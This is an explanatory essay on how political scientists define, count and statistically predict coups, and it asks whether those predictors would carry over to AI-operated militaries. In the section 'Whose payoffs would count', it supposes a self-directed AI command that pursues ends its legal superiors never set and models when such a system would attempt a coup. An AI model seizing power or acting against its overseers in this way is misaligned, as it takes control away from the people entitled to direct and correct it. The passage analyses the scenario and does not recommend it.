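# Statistical predictors of coups and whether they apply to AI-operated militaries

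## What a coup is and how coups are counted

A coup d'état is an attempt by people inside a state, most often soldiers, to remove its leader by illegal means. A coup needs far fewer people than a revolution or a civil war, and it can be over in hours. Coups were most frequent in the 1960s and 1970s, grew rarer after the Cold War, and have returned in several African countries since 2020. Since the 1970s, political scientists have used data from many countries to study which governments face coups and when. They have identified predictors, which are measured variables, such as national income or a recent coup, that are correlated with the rate of later coups but may not cause them.

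These findings describe armed forces made up of people. An AI-operated military, in which AI systems do most of the work that soldiers and officers do now, does not exist. Whether the known predictors would apply to such a force depends on how each of them works. A pay cut can give a human officer a motive that a machine may lack, whereas a capital that one brigade can seize is vulnerable to whoever commands the brigade. Judging whether the predictors apply requires knowing what the researchers counted and how.

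### Where the definition draws its lines

*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne 2011) compared 14 earlier studies and defined a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other state elites to remove the sitting executive. Many later studies have adopted this definition, which doesn't require that anyone die or that the plotters be soldiers. For example, Mamadou Dia, the prime minister of Senegal, led an attempt in 1962 that failed because he could not win enough support in the army. A list restricted to military plotters would leave out his failed attempt but include successful coups by soldiers, and so would overstate how often coups succeed.

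A mutiny is a rebellion by soldiers over their conditions that does not target the ruler. Powell and Thyne give the example of Nepalese police who revolted against their officers over inferior food rations and never challenged the prime minister. The fighting in Niger's capital on 29 August 2026 is much harder to classify. Young soldiers took officers hostage at an air base and fired on what the defence minister called "sensitive sites". AP (2026) described an apparent mutiny by troops aggrieved over worsening militant violence. But Ehigiator's *Gunshots, Explosions Rock Presidential Palace, Airport in Failed Coup* (2026) reported that a security source had told AFP that soldiers tried to enter the presidential palace. State television also went off the air for about an hour. The soldiers' demands were still unknown when allAfrica's *Emmanuel Macron sous le feu des accusations de l'aes* (2026)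 asked whether this had been a coup attempt or just an outburst of anger. The coup researcher Salah Ben Hammou, in allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026), called it an apparent attempt to seize power, and Powell and Thyne tentatively entered it as a coup attempt on their public list. The classification depends on what the soldiers meant to do with General Tchiani, the head of the junta, which outsiders can only infer from the buildings they attacked.

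Plots are not counted, because an attempt must be "overt". In October 2000, for example, the government of Haiti arrested eight senior police officers over an alleged conspiracy. The list excludes this event because nobody had yet moved to take power, and nobody can tell whether the officers would have.

A revolution, unlike a coup, comes from outside the state. Thousands of students protested and rioted against the South Korean government in March 1960, and President Rhee eventually resigned, but no one within the government tried to seize power. In Madagascar in October 2025, an elite army unit ousted the president after a mass uprising of young people, and observers count that as a coup because soldiers removed him. Powell and Thyne also classify cases with foreign involvement by who carried out the overthrow. They count the overthrow of Mosaddeq in Iran in 1953 as a coup despite the CIA's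 part in it, because Iranians carried it out, but they don't count the fall of Idi Amin to the Tanzanian army in 1979.

Killing the ruler counts as a coup only when the killers belong to a conspiracy inside the state. The killing of King Faisal II of Iraq in 1958 counts for this reason. Powell and Thyne exclude the assassination of President Habyarimana of Rwanda in 1994 because they judge that the attack came from outside the government.

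In a self-coup, a leader already in office illegally seizes extra power or extends his own tenure. For example, Khaled el-Azm became premier of Syria in 1962 by a lawful vote of confidence and later sought powers beyond the constitution. Powell and Thyne removed 52 self-coups, so their counts omit rulers who use an obedient army to stay in office.

Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful if the perpetrators seize power and hold it for at least seven days. The men who deposed Mikhail Gorbachev in 1991 lasted three days, so the Soviet coup is a failure in the data. Powell and Thyne concede that a week is somewhat arbitrary. They considered a definition from the political scientist Rosemary O'Kane, under which a coup succeeds if it installs a government of the conspirators' own choosing. They rejected it because it requires knowing what the conspirators wanted, which is harder to check than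 how long they held power. Intentions are hard to judge in cases like the 2005 coup in Mauritania, whose leaders removed the president and then held elections in which they barred members of the military from standing.

### How researchers build a list, and where the lists differ

Powell and Thyne merged the 14 earlier datasets, which gave them 2,141 candidate events between 1950 and 2006. Many were duplicates that lacked an exact date, and matching these left 1,259 alleged coups. For 377 of them, at least two sources agreed on the date and the outcome, and a search of newspapers and archives confirmed another 73. Powell and Thyne excluded the rest, mostly because they could find no evidence of the event (171), saw no open move to take power (167), or judged it to be rebel fighting (153). A further search of the press up to 2010 added seven new cases, for a total of 457 attempts in 94 states,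 of which 227 succeeded. Africa had 169 of the attempts, the Americas 145, and Europe 12.

About 77 per cent of the sources Powell and Thyne list are from the *New York Times*, so they may have missed coups in places with few Western reporters. They checked whether the events they could not verify came disproportionately from certain regions or decades, and found no statistically significant pattern. This is mildly reassuring, but the check only covers events that some earlier scholar had already heard of, so it would miss a short-lived attempt that nobody wrote down.

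The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, records a wider range of events. Version 2.2.2 of its dataset covers 1945 to early 2026 and contains 1,161 events: 472 realised coups, 408 attempted coups and 281 conspiracies. It also labels self-coups, which it calls auto-coups. Researchers who use all 1,161 events are therefore using a different definition of "coup" from those who use Powell and Thyne's list.

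Other datasets classify coups by who led them or what they were meant to change. *The Varieties of Coups D'état* (Chin, Carter and Wright, 2021) introduced Colpus, which separates coups that change the whole regime from those that replace the leader but keep the same group in power. In the Colpus data, poverty predicts the first kind but not the second. *Coup leaders* (Eschenauer-Engler and Herre, 2023) identified the leaders of 474 coups between 1950 and 2020. Most were soldiers. Senior officers were the largest group, but middle-ranking and junior soldiers made up a substantial share.

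Whether Habyarimana's death counts as a coup depends on whom the coder holds responsible. Powell and Thyne's article treats it as an assassination from outside the state, and therefore not a coup. The data appendix to *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* (2017), which uses a stricter version of their definition, lists Rwanda in April 1994 as a successful reshuffling coup. Powell and Thyne's data include the fall of Bokassa in the Central African Republic in 1979, but the appendix excludes it because French paratroopers led the operation and their local ally had already broken with the regime. Classifying each failed attempt also required deciding whether success would have changed the regime or only the leader, a judgement the appendix describes as subjective.

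Plots cause more trouble than any other category. A conspiracy that its members abandon may leave no record, and newspapers often ignore the ones that surface. The Cline Center requires at least two sources for each event, a sensible rule that a well-kept secret will usually fail. Its successive versions give some idea of how much a later search can turn up:

| Category in the Cline data | Version 2.1.3 (to end of 2023) | Version 2.2.2 (to early 2026) | Growth |
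|---|---|---|---|
| Realised coups | 443 | 472 | 7% |
| Attempted coups | 352 | 408 | 16% |
| Conspiracies | 205 | 281 | 37% |
| All events | 1,000 | 1,161 | 16% |

Of the 161 added events, 66 came from cases that Powell and Thyne had discarded and 47 from Colpus, so most of the growth came from re-examining other scholars' lists. The number of conspiracies counted depends heavily on how thoroughly researchers search, but the count of successful coups barely changes because a change of ruler is difficult to miss.

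Governments can also inflate the number of plots, because an alleged conspiracy gives them a convenient reason to arrest rivals. This is part of why Powell and Thyne leave plots out. It also makes recent cases from the Sahel hard to assess. After a reported coup attempt in August 2025, Mali's junta arrested two generals and more than fifty other military personnel, according to allAfrica's *The Palace Guard Against the Trenches* (2026). In January 2026, Burkina Faso's rulers announced that they had uncovered a plot by the man they had overthrown. *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* separately marks attempts that may have been staged, where the ruler is the only source of evidence and his opponents accuse him of inventing them. Undetected plots and invented ones do not cancel out, since they occur in different countries for different reasons.

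### The count since 2020

By October 2023, Powell and Thyne had counted 492 coup attempts worldwide since 1950, and 245 of them had succeeded, according to VOA's *By The Numbers*. Almost all of the recent attempts took place in Africa. In early 2022, Axios' *Coups are making a comeback* described Myanmar's February 2021 takeover as the only attempt outside the continent since 2016.

The number of successful coups in Africa since 2020 is nearly settled. allAfrica's *Coup Contagion?* (December 2025) lists eleven: two each in Mali and Burkina Faso, and one each in Guinea, Chad, Sudan, Niger, Gabon, Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau. Yekple and Mitkov's *Why African Publics Turn to Military Coups* (2026) also gives eleven. Two of the listed cases do not fit the definition well. Chad's president had already died commanding troops against insurgents when his son, a general, took his place, so there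 was no sitting executive to remove. In Guinea-Bissau, according to PressAfrik's *Guinée-Bissau*, the president announced his own overthrow, and the opposition suspects that he staged it to escape an electoral defeat, which he denies.

The number of failed coups is less certain. *Coup Contagion?* counts the attempt in Benin in late 2025 as the fifth failure of the period. But Powell and Thyne counted 13 attempts in Africa from 2021 to 2023 alone, eight of them successful, according to Index on Censorship's *Africa’s appetite for coups grows as military leaders strengthen their grip* (2025), which makes five failures before Benin. ADF Magazine adds a failed attempt in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2024. Powell and Thyne appear not to count it, because their total of African failures rose by only one between October 2023 and early 2026. On their data, Africa had about 17 attempts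 from 2020 to the end of 2025, and Niger in August 2026 makes 18 if the provisional entry stands. When they added Niger, Powell and Thyne also announced larger updates that would substantially revise the list, so this figure may change.

The wave is real but smaller than the earlier peak. Thirteen attempts in three years is a little over four a year, whereas *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts*, an analysis of Powell and Thyne's data, reports 18 worldwide in 1966.

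### How to read a coup regression

To compare countries that had coups with countries that didn't, researchers turn a list of coup attempts into a panel, a table with one row for each country in each year. Each row, called a country-year, has a 1 if a coup attempt took place and a 0 if none did, along with other measurements such as income per head. "Niger, 2023" is one country-year. *Global coups, 1979 to 2010*, a table included in the statistical software package spduration, is built on Powell and Thyne's list and has 5,828 rows, or about 182 countries a year.

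Yearly rows lose some detail. Burkina Faso had two coups in 2022, but both are recorded as a single 1 in that year's row. A panel of country-months records them separately and can show whether a coup came before or after an election in the same year. It has twelve times as many rows but adds less information than that, because many variables, such as national income, are usually annual figures repeated across all twelve months.

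The base rate is the share of rows that contain a coup. In Baker, Eltokhy and Guo's 2026 panel, 839 of 10,764 country-years are coup years, about 8 per cent. Spread evenly over months, that would be roughly 0.65 per cent per country-month. The base rate depends on the list of coups used. Powell and Thyne's 492 attempts could fill at most 4.6 per cent of a panel of that size, so the 2026 panel must use a broader definition of a coup year. A forecaster's share of correct answers can mislead when coups are rare, because someone who always predicts "no coup" would be right in 92 per cent of the panel's country-years without identifying any coups.

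A regression estimates how the chance of a coup varies with several predictors at once. Because the outcome is yes or no, many studies use logistic regression, which works with odds, the chance of a coup divided by the chance of none:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots$$

Here *p* is the probability of a coup in a given row, the *x*'s are the predictors and the *b*'s are the coefficients. Each coefficient is the change in the logarithm of the odds when its predictor rises by one unit and the others stay the same. How much the probability changes depends on the starting risk. An invented coefficient of 0.7, for example, would roughly double the odds. This would raise the probability from 8 per cent to between 14 and 15 per cent in a country with average risk, and from 1 per cent to about 2 per cent in a very safe country. Each coefficient measures only an association. If poor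 countries have more coups, the coefficient on income may reflect poverty itself or something else that poor countries share.

Fixed effects deal with part of that problem. A country fixed effect replaces the common *a* with a separate starting level for each country, which absorbs whatever stays constant there, such as its colonial history or geography. The coefficient then rests on comparisons of a country with itself, such as whether Ghana had more coups in its poorer years than in its richer ones. Year fixed effects do the same for shocks that affect all countries together, such as the end of the Cold War. In a logistic regression with country fixed effects, a country that never had a coup contributes nothing to the estimate, because its own starting level already accounts for the absence of coups. With Powell and Thyne's data for 1950 to 2010, that would leave only the 94 states that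 had a coup attempt. A predictor that hardly changes within countries may lose its association with coups for the same reason, even if it matters a great deal between countries.

Precision depends far more on the number of coups than on the number of rows in the dataset. Researchers express the uncertainty as a 95 per cent confidence interval, a range built by a method that captures the true value in 95 of 100 repeated samples. Suppose some condition holds in 100 country-years and coups occur in 12 of them. That rate is one and a half times the 8 per cent base rate, but the interval runs from about 6 to 20 per cent, so the condition might make no difference.

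Published coup figures can also rest on small samples. Powell and Thyne noted that 12 of the 18 attempts from 2003 to 2010 had succeeded, or 67 per cent against a long-run average of 48 per cent. With only 18 cases, the confidence interval runs from about 41 to 87 per cent, so the apparent spike could easily be chance. Even these ranges are too narrow, because they treat each coup as independent. In the analysis of Powell and Thyne's data that gave the figure for 1966, Bolivia, Argentina and Sudan alone account for 60 attempts, and repeated attempts in one country provide less information about coups in general than the same number spread across many countries.

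## Wanting a coup and being able to carry one out

A regression can show that poor countries have more coups, but not whether poverty gives officers a reason to rebel or leaves the government too weak to stop them. If machines replaced the officers, the government would still be weak, but the reason to rebel might disappear.

### Disposition and opportunity

The British political scientist Samuel Finer argued in *The Man on Horseback* (1962) that soldiers intervene in politics only when they have both the disposition and the opportunity. He defined disposition as a conscious motive combined with the will to act on it. Officers may believe they alone guard the national interest, or they may want to protect their region, the army's privileges or their own careers. Finer thought such motives lead to action only once they turn into an emotion, often because someone has wounded the army's pride.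 Spanish officers, for example, blamed civilians for a humiliating defeat in Morocco in 1921, and two years later General Primo de Rivera seized power.

The opportunity for a coup is greatest when the government relies heavily on the army and the public respects soldiers more than politicians. Before 1958, Iraq's rulers used martial law to suppress a hostile urban population. In 1958 the prime minister, Nuri es-Said, felt secure enough to order troops to march through Baghdad on their way to Jordan. The officers who led them had been conspiring for three years, and the order put them in the capital with their men. They seized its key points and killed Nuri and the king.

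Finer set out the four combinations of disposition and opportunity. Soldiers intervene if they have both and don't if they have neither. Opportunity without disposition usually leads to no lasting intervention. General Mahmud became premier of Iraq in 1952 to restore order but resigned two months later, reportedly because he had no political ambitions. Disposition without opportunity produces failed coups. General Sanjurjo knew that his 1932 rising in Spain would fail, but he felt honour-bound to try.

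The two conditions can also reinforce each other. Finer noted that officers who realise nobody can stop them may start to want power for that reason. He also thought that civilian misrule gives an army both motive and opportunity. So a variable that measures government weakness may predict coups partly because weakness tempts human officers.

Finer also asked why most armies obey. The American political scientist Samuel Huntington had argued that professionalism keeps officers absorbed in their own work, so they leave politics to politicians. Finer pointed out that the German and Japanese officer corps were highly professional and had intervened anyway. Professional officers may see themselves as servants of the state rather than of the government of the day, and then decide for themselves what the state needs. In Finer's view, officers are restrained by a firm belief that civilians have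 the right to decide.

### Structural causes and triggers

Belkin and Schofer (2003), in *Toward a Structural Understanding of Coup Risk*, objected that "opportunity" covers both whether a country's institutions leave room for a coup and whether its government is actively blocking one. A country without recent coups may therefore still be vulnerable. When they wrote, neither France nor Syria had had a successful coup for more than thirty years, yet specialists would have agreed that Syria was at much greater risk. In countries such as the United States, strong civilian institutions and the rule of law leave the army no opening. Syria's government had blocked coups with patronage, rival forces and an army stacked with ethnic loyalists, and if it had stopped, conspiracies would probably have resumed.

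To capture that vulnerability, Belkin and Schofer separated structural causes, which make coups possible, from triggers, which set off a particular coup. Structural causes change slowly and lie deep in the political system. Triggers can appear suddenly and tend not to cause coups where the structural causes are absent. Belkin and Schofer classed a government's legitimacy as structural, for example, because it usually takes years to develop, and officers' grievances as triggers, because these can change quite suddenly and are not a feature of the regime's institutions. The two categories overlap, and of 21 causes they collected from earlier work, they classed nine as structural, seven as triggers and five as both.

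Triggers and structural causes can each affect either disposition or opportunity. According to *Armies in Politics*, a review of the research (Arbatli 2020), background causes such as economic conditions create motives, while triggers such as protests and civil wars give plotters their opportunity. But a pay cut can create a motive overnight, and a government that sits in one poorly defended city may offer an opportunity for decades. Knowing how fast a cause changes is useful to forecasters. According to an LSE student project, *Can We Predict Which Countries Are Most at Risk of a Coup?*, rapid political and economic shifts predict coups more reliably than long-run levels alone. But knowing how fast a cause changes doesn't tell forecasters whether it depends on human officers.

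### The decision as a sum

Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt (2016), in *When to Expect a Coup D’État?*, put motives and opportunities into one formula, which they adapted from the economics of crime. They assume that plotters are rational and attempt a coup if

$$pB + (1-p)C > S$$

Here *p* is the probability of success, *B* is the payoff from a successful coup, *C* is the payoff from a failed one (a negative number), and *S* is the value of the status quo. Suppose success is worth 10 to a group of officers and failure is worth −8.

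| Chance of success | Value of the status quo | Expected value of an attempt | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−8) = 1 | No coup |
| 0.7 | 2 | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−8) = 4.6 | Coup |
| 0.7 | 5 | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−8) = 4.6 | No coup |

Between the first row and the second, the officers want exactly what they wanted before, but their chances have improved. Between the second and the third, their chances stay the same and they have become more content, perhaps because the ruler raised their pay. Rearranging the formula gives the lowest chance of success that would persuade them:

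$$p > \frac{S-C}{B-C}$$

These officers need at least a 56 per cent chance of success if the status quo is worth 2, and at least 72 per cent if it is worth 5.

In Finer's terms, *p* belongs mostly to opportunity, and *B*, *C* and *S* belong mostly to disposition. *C* depends on disposition even though the government decides how to punish plotters, because exile or execution deters only someone who wants to avoid it.

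Gassebner and colleagues sorted the proposed causes of coups by the term each seems to affect most. Abundant natural resources raise *B*, because whoever controls the state controls the resources. Repressive governments make *C* worse. A cut in military spending that a new government could reverse makes a coup more attractive relative to the status quo. They found that researchers justify most predictors by their effect on *p*. For instance, weak institutions offer less resistance, and a recent coup shows plotters that they can organise in secret.

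Many variables affect more than one term, as Gassebner and colleagues acknowledge. Oil makes a state more tempting to seize, but it also pays for the guards who protect the ruler. A generous military budget keeps officers content but also equips them to take the capital. A regression coefficient on oil or military spending combines these opposing effects, which may cancel out.

The formula can also describe coups that look reckless. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* gives the example of Idi Amin, who overthrew President Obote of Uganda in 1971 while Obote was trying to remove him from his command. The threat of removal worsened Amin's status quo, which lowered the chance of success needed for a coup to be worth attempting. If *S* fell to −5 in the example above, a 17 per cent chance would be enough. The formula fits Sanjurjo's rising only if honour counts as a payoff, but if any motive can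 count, no attempt could contradict it. The formula is therefore better for sorting predictors than for explaining individual plotters.

### Whose payoffs would count

Armed forces already use software to sort surveillance images, suggest targets and steer drones, but people are still in command. The US Defense Department's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise human judgement over the use of force. Because there is no AI-operated military to observe, claims about one have to rest on reasoning about how coups happen, and the conclusions depend on who or what is in command.

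In an officer-commanded automated force, human officers command machines that do the soldiers' work. The officers' payoffs enter the formula as they do now, because officers can still resent a pay cut, want power and fear execution. Ordinary soldiers' payoffs no longer enter it. Plotters would have fewer people to persuade, which might raise *p*.

An obedient AI force also has AI systems in its command posts, and they carry out the orders of whoever has recognised authority. The relevant payoffs are those of the people who can give those orders, or who could make the systems accept them as the authority. A defence minister or the engineers who maintain the software might be in that position. A ruler who used the force to stay in office illegally would be carrying out a self-coup, which the usual coup counts leave out.

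An obedient AI force would be least predictable when people disagreed about who had authority. In 1952, General Douglas MacArthur objected to the idea that soldiers owe their first loyalty to whoever temporarily runs the executive, rather than to the country and its constitution. Finer thought MacArthur's own view was the dangerous one, because soldiers who separate the nation from its government soon invent their own version of the national interest. The force's designers would face the same choice. If the systems obeyed the president, they would help a president who broke the law. Obeying the constitution instead would require them to interpret it.

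A self-directed AI force has AI commanders that pursue ends their legal superiors did not set. The payoffs in the formula would be those of the AI systems, if the systems weighed outcomes consistently enough for the formula to apply. Removing human motives could raise or lower the risk. An AI commander that gained nothing from holding power would have no reason to attempt a coup, however easy it was. If an AI commander valued success at 10 and the status quo at 2, like the officers in the example, but was indifferent to punishment, *C* would be 0. It would then need only a 20 per cent chance of success, compared with 56 per cent for the officers.

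Whether a predictor would carry over to any of these forces depends on how it is linked to coups, whether that link needs a human officer, and whether researchers could still measure the predictor. Edward Luttwak, a strategist whom Belkin and Schofer cite, held that a coup is possible only where the institutions of state are concentrated in a political centre. That condition would apply to any armed force that could reach the centre, and researchers could still measure it. Higher military pay discourages coups by making the status quo worth more to officers, so it needs someone who wants to be paid. Pay would also become harder to measure through military spending per soldier, which would rise steeply as machines replaced soldiers, even if nobody's pay had changed.

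### Estimating desirability and feasibility separately

If researchers could measure how much of each predictor's effect comes from disposition, they could answer the question about human officers with data. In *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change*, Baker, Eltokhy and Guo (2026) attempted something similar by estimating separately how desirable a coup is to its potential participants and how strong the regime is.

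They treat each country-year as a game with two stages. In the first stage, potential participants learn *b*, the average benefit they would get from a successful coup. This benefit depends on measured characteristics of the country, such as income, and on a random term. If *b* is above zero, an attempt takes place. Because the random term follows a standard normal distribution, the probability of an attempt is

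$$\Pr(\text{attempt}) = \Phi(X\beta)$$

where *X* stands for the country's characteristics, *β* for their coefficients and Φ for the cumulative normal distribution.

In the second stage, each person decides whether to join. Nobody knows the regime's exact strength, *θ*. Each person receives a private and slightly inaccurate signal of it, and joins if the regime looks weak enough. The coup succeeds if the share of people who join is at least as large as *θ*. Participants gain *b* if the coup succeeds and lose 1 if it fails, so a person who is undecided must believe in a probability of success *P* at which

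$$Pb - (1-P) = 0$$

Gassebner and colleagues use this rule, with the status quo worth 0 and failure worth −1. When the signals are almost exact, the coup succeeds if the regime's strength is at or below *b*/(1 + *b*), where *b* is the benefit of success. A benefit of 1 is therefore enough to bring down a regime with a strength of up to 0.5, and a benefit of 3 raises that limit to 0.75.

Economists call this a global game. Without the private signals, the same situation could end in two ways, because each person wants to join if the others do and stay home if they don't. A small amount of uncertainty leaves only one prediction, which researchers can compare with data.

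Baker and colleagues used the Cline Center's list of coups. Missing data reduced their main sample to 5,076 country-years. Of these, 398 had a coup, and 173 of those coups succeeded. Higher income, faster growth, longer-lasting regimes and more democratic institutions are all associated with a lower benefit from a coup, and therefore with fewer attempts. In most versions of the model, none of the four is clearly associated with regime strength.

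In a simulation where every country scored one standard deviation higher on the Polity index, a common measure of democracy, the number of coups fell from 398 to about 370, or 7 per cent. This estimate leaves out any indirect effect of democracy, for example through economic growth.

The 7 per cent figure is a rough guide. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the democracy coefficient runs from about −0.020 to −0.002, so the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate. The coefficient also implies a larger fall than the simulation does. For a country at average risk, a rise of one standard deviation (about 7 points on the index) would lower the yearly chance of an attempt from 7.8 to about 6.8 per cent, a fall of 13 per cent.

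These results conflict with how Gassebner and colleagues sorted the same variables. They placed income, growth and democracy mainly under *p*, arguing that rich democracies have institutions that can resist a coup and that a weak economy helps plotters coordinate. If Baker and colleagues are right, these variables predict coups mainly by affecting what plotters want, and might predict little in a force whose commanders wanted something else.

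However, the split depends on the model's assumption that an attempt takes place whenever the benefit is positive, and that regime strength affects only whether it succeeds. Any variable that predicts attempts therefore has to count as a cause of desirability. Suppose a ruler creates a palace guard that cuts the officers' chance of success from 0.7 to 0.5. In the earlier example, with a status quo worth 2, that is enough to make them call off the coup, even though they want power as much as before. The data would show one fewer attempt, and in the model, only a lower benefit could account for the difference.

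The simulation of coup-proofing shows the effect of this assumption. When Baker and colleagues raised their measure of coup-proofing by one standard deviation, the number of attempts stayed at exactly 398, because coup-proofing cannot affect attempts in their equations. Successful coups rose by about 16 per cent and failed ones fell by 12 per cent. It would be odd if coup-proofing helped plotters, and Baker and colleagues suggest that governments adopt it because they are already vulnerable.

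They also report that their estimates barely change when they let coup-proofing affect both benefit and strength, or when they add controls for region and decade. The estimates therefore don't depend on which variables go in which equation. But these checks can't show that plotters ignore their chances of success, because that assumption is built into every version of the model.

The model also uses all 5,076 country-years to estimate the benefit, but only the 398 with coups to estimate regime strength. A real link between income and regime strength could easily go undetected in a sample that small. Some of the 398 may also be unsuitable evidence. Baker and colleagues classed conspiratorial coups as weak attacks, and in the full dataset all 198 of these failed. If they are the Cline Center's "conspiracies", many were plots that the authorities stopped before anyone moved to take power, so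 they provide little evidence of whether the regime could have survived an attack.

*Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* makes the opposite assumption, that the decision to attempt a coup depends mainly on the perceived chance of success. It treats the gain from success and the loss from failure as roughly equal and sets the value of the status quo at zero, so plotters should act only if their chance is above 50 per cent. It cites the success rate since 1950, 49.9 per cent, as support. But if plotters judged their chances accurately and never acted on less than 50 per cent, their average success rate would be higher, because some would have much better odds than the minimum. Either many plotters accept worse odds or they overestimate their chances.

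## Which predictors hold up across models and forecasts

Researchers have proposed about a hundred causes of coups. Most of the evidence comes from regressions in which each researcher chose which other variables to include, and readers can take a significant result in one of them to mean three different things. The variable may be a robust predictor, meaning that its coefficient keeps the same sign under most reasonable choices of the other variables. It may improve forecasts, meaning that it helps identify coups in years not used to build the model. Or it may be a cause, meaning that changing it would change the number of coups.

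A variable can help predict coups without causing them. The Predictive Heuristics coup forecasts for 2020 used mobile phones per head, among many other variables. Phone ownership may help a forecaster because it tracks wealth, but giving people phones would be unlikely to prevent a coup. Some causes are also useless for forecasting. *Political Fragility* (Cebotari, Chueca-Montuenga and colleagues, 2024), a study for the IMF, mentions the July 2023 coup in Niger, which reportedly began because the head of the presidential guard had been fired. No annual dataset could have recorded the firing in time to give warning of the coup.

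### Three million regressions

Gassebner and colleagues reviewed 42 earlier studies and found little agreement on which variables belong in a coup regression. Even income per head, the most common variable, appeared in fewer than 80 per cent of the studies, and many variables appeared in only one. Researchers can therefore choose, knowingly or not, a combination that favours their own theory. Extreme bounds analysis, which the economist Edward Leamer proposed in the 1980s, prevents this by running regressions with all the combinations.

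Gassebner and colleagues assembled monthly data on 164 countries from 1952 to 2011 and tested 66 factors. They included seven of these in every regression because at least a dozen earlier studies had used them: income per head, the previous year's economic growth, democracy, whether the country had ever had a coup, and three terms for the time since the last one, which allow the risk to fade along a curve. For each of the other 59 factors, they ran one regression with that factor and the basic seven, then repeated it with every possible set of one, two or three of the remaining 58. This took about 32,600 regressions per factor and almost two million for all 59. Repeating all of this with country fixed effects instead of region fixed effects brought the total to more than three million.

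Under Leamer's rule, a factor fails if its sign is uncertain in even one of thousands of regressions. Few factors can pass that test, so Gassebner and colleagues used a milder rule from the economist Xavier Sala-i-Martin. Each regression produces an estimate and a standard error, which define a bell curve of plausible values. A factor's score is the larger share of the area under all its curves that lies on one side of zero. It runs from 0.5, when either sign is equally likely, to 1. Growth, for example, has an average coefficient of −0.0148 and an average standard error of 0.0073. A single curve with those values would have about 98 per cent of its area below zero, but growth's actual score is 0.956 because some combinations of variables give weaker estimates.

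A factor needs more than 0.90 to count as robust, though some economists insist on 0.95. These are the scores for a selection of factors:

| Factor | Region fixed effects | Country fixed effects |
|---|---|---|
| Any previous coup | 0.997 | 0.678 |
| Government crises | 0.991 | 0.987 |
| Growth in the previous year | 0.956 | 0.930 |
| Purges | 0.935 | 0.952 |
| Security of property rights | 0.915 | 0.952 |
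| Civil war | 0.869 | 0.962 |
| Military officer as chief executive | 0.863 | 0.781 |
| Number of soldiers | 0.741 | 0.505 |
| Military spending per soldier | 0.732 | 0.639 |
| Income per head | 0.704 | 0.799 |
| Democracy | 0.616 | 0.526 |
| Number of separate military organisations | 0.506 | 0.624 |

With region fixed effects, eight of the 59 additional factors pass the 0.90 threshold, and only government crises would pass at 0.95. Income and democracy fail in both columns, as does every measure of the military, including total military spending and its growth. A previous coup drops out in the second column because it can change only once in each country.

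The scores measure how consistently a predictor's effect has the same sign, and a consistent effect can still be small. On average, a previous coup adds 1.3 percentage points to the chance of a coup in a given month, and a government crisis adds 0.6. Both increases are large relative to the baseline, since fewer than one country-month in a hundred contains a coup. A ten-point drop in growth adds only about 0.15 percentage points.

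A predictor can also score high without anyone understanding why. Faster population growth passes the test as a predictor of fewer coups, which surprised Gassebner and colleagues. The only earlier study to test it, on African states in the 1960s, had linked it to more coups. Cebotari and colleagues later found that weak economic growth raises the predicted risk of a coup more where the population is growing faster.

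### What a failed test leaves open

Gassebner and colleagues warn that a factor may matter even if it fails their test, but this is inconsistent with their conclusion that democracy and income "do not affect" vulnerability to coups. A factor may score low because it is badly measured or because its effect changes direction. They modelled every factor's effect as linear or logarithmic, although some earlier work had found that dividing an army into rival organisations has a curved effect on coups.

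Another possibility is that the regression controls for something the factor itself caused. Suppose poverty explains why 60 per cent of poor countries had a coup soon after independence, compared with 10 per cent of rich ones. Suppose also that the yearly risk since then has depended only on this history, at 5 per cent for countries with a past coup and 1 per cent for those without. The average risk is then 3.4 per cent in poor countries and 1.4 per cent in rich ones. But a regression that includes past coups compares poor and rich countries with the same history, so it gives income a coefficient of zero, even though poverty is the reason the average risk is more than twice as high in poor countries.

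All three million regressions include past coups and recent growth, which could partly explain why income doesn't hold up as a predictor. Leaving those variables out would create the opposite problem. A past coup can also make a country poorer, so income's estimated effect would then include the effect of the coup. To choose between the two regressions, a researcher has to know which variable came first and what it affected. Running more combinations can't settle that, because the procedure treats a shared cause and an intermediate step the same way.

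### How accurate the forecasts are

A regression may fit past coups well only because researchers built it using data on those coups. Forecasters therefore test models out of sample, by fitting them to one set of years and checking their predictions against later years.

Beger, Dorff and Ward (2014) wrote *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014* for a CIA-funded forecasting project. They tried to predict any change of leader that breaks a state's own rules, including when protests drive out a president. Coups made up about a third of the 45 cases between March 2001 and March 2014. The researchers built seven models on different themes, such as protest and financial trouble. Each model estimates whether a country is at risk at all and, separately, how soon a change will come if it is. They then averaged the models' predictions, giving more weight to models that had predicted well and whose predictions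 differed from the rest.

In the test months, the combined model had an AUC of 0.84, which means that given a random country-month with an irregular change and a random one without, it would assign the higher risk to the one with the change 84 per cent of the time. Guessing would score 50 per cent. But a government that wants warnings also needs to know the recall, the share of real events that the model flagged, and the precision, the share of flags that were correct. At the threshold Beger and colleagues chose, recall was 25 per cent and precision 7 per cent. The model caught two of the eight changes and raised 25 false alarms.

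The false alarms come mostly from the rarity of the event. Over the whole period from 2001 to 2014, the data contain 44 country-months with an irregular change and 25,704 without. At a lower threshold, the model flagged half of the changes and 8.6 per cent of the quiet months. An error rate of 8.6 per cent may sound tolerable, but it amounts to 2,199 false alarms for 22 correct ones. If *r* is the recall, *f* the share of quiet months wrongly flagged and *π* the base rate, then

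$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)} = \frac{0.5 \times 0.0017}{0.5 \times 0.0017 + 0.086 \times 0.9983} \approx 0.01$$

If half of all months contained an irregular change, the same *r* and *f* would give a precision of 85 per cent. At the real base rate, to catch half of the changes and have half of the flags be correct, a forecaster would have to flag fewer than one in a thousand of the months without a change. A stricter threshold produces fewer false alarms but also misses more changes. When Beger and colleagues raised theirs, the false alarms fell to 77, but the model missed 40 of the 44 changes.

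Of the 77 false alarms, 38 fell within six months of an irregular change, though the paper's wording could include alarms raised just after one. The model was much more accurate when Beger and colleagues combined the months into years, catching four of the eight changes in the test period with only five false alarms. A yearly warning is easier to get right, but it gives a government much less idea of when to act.

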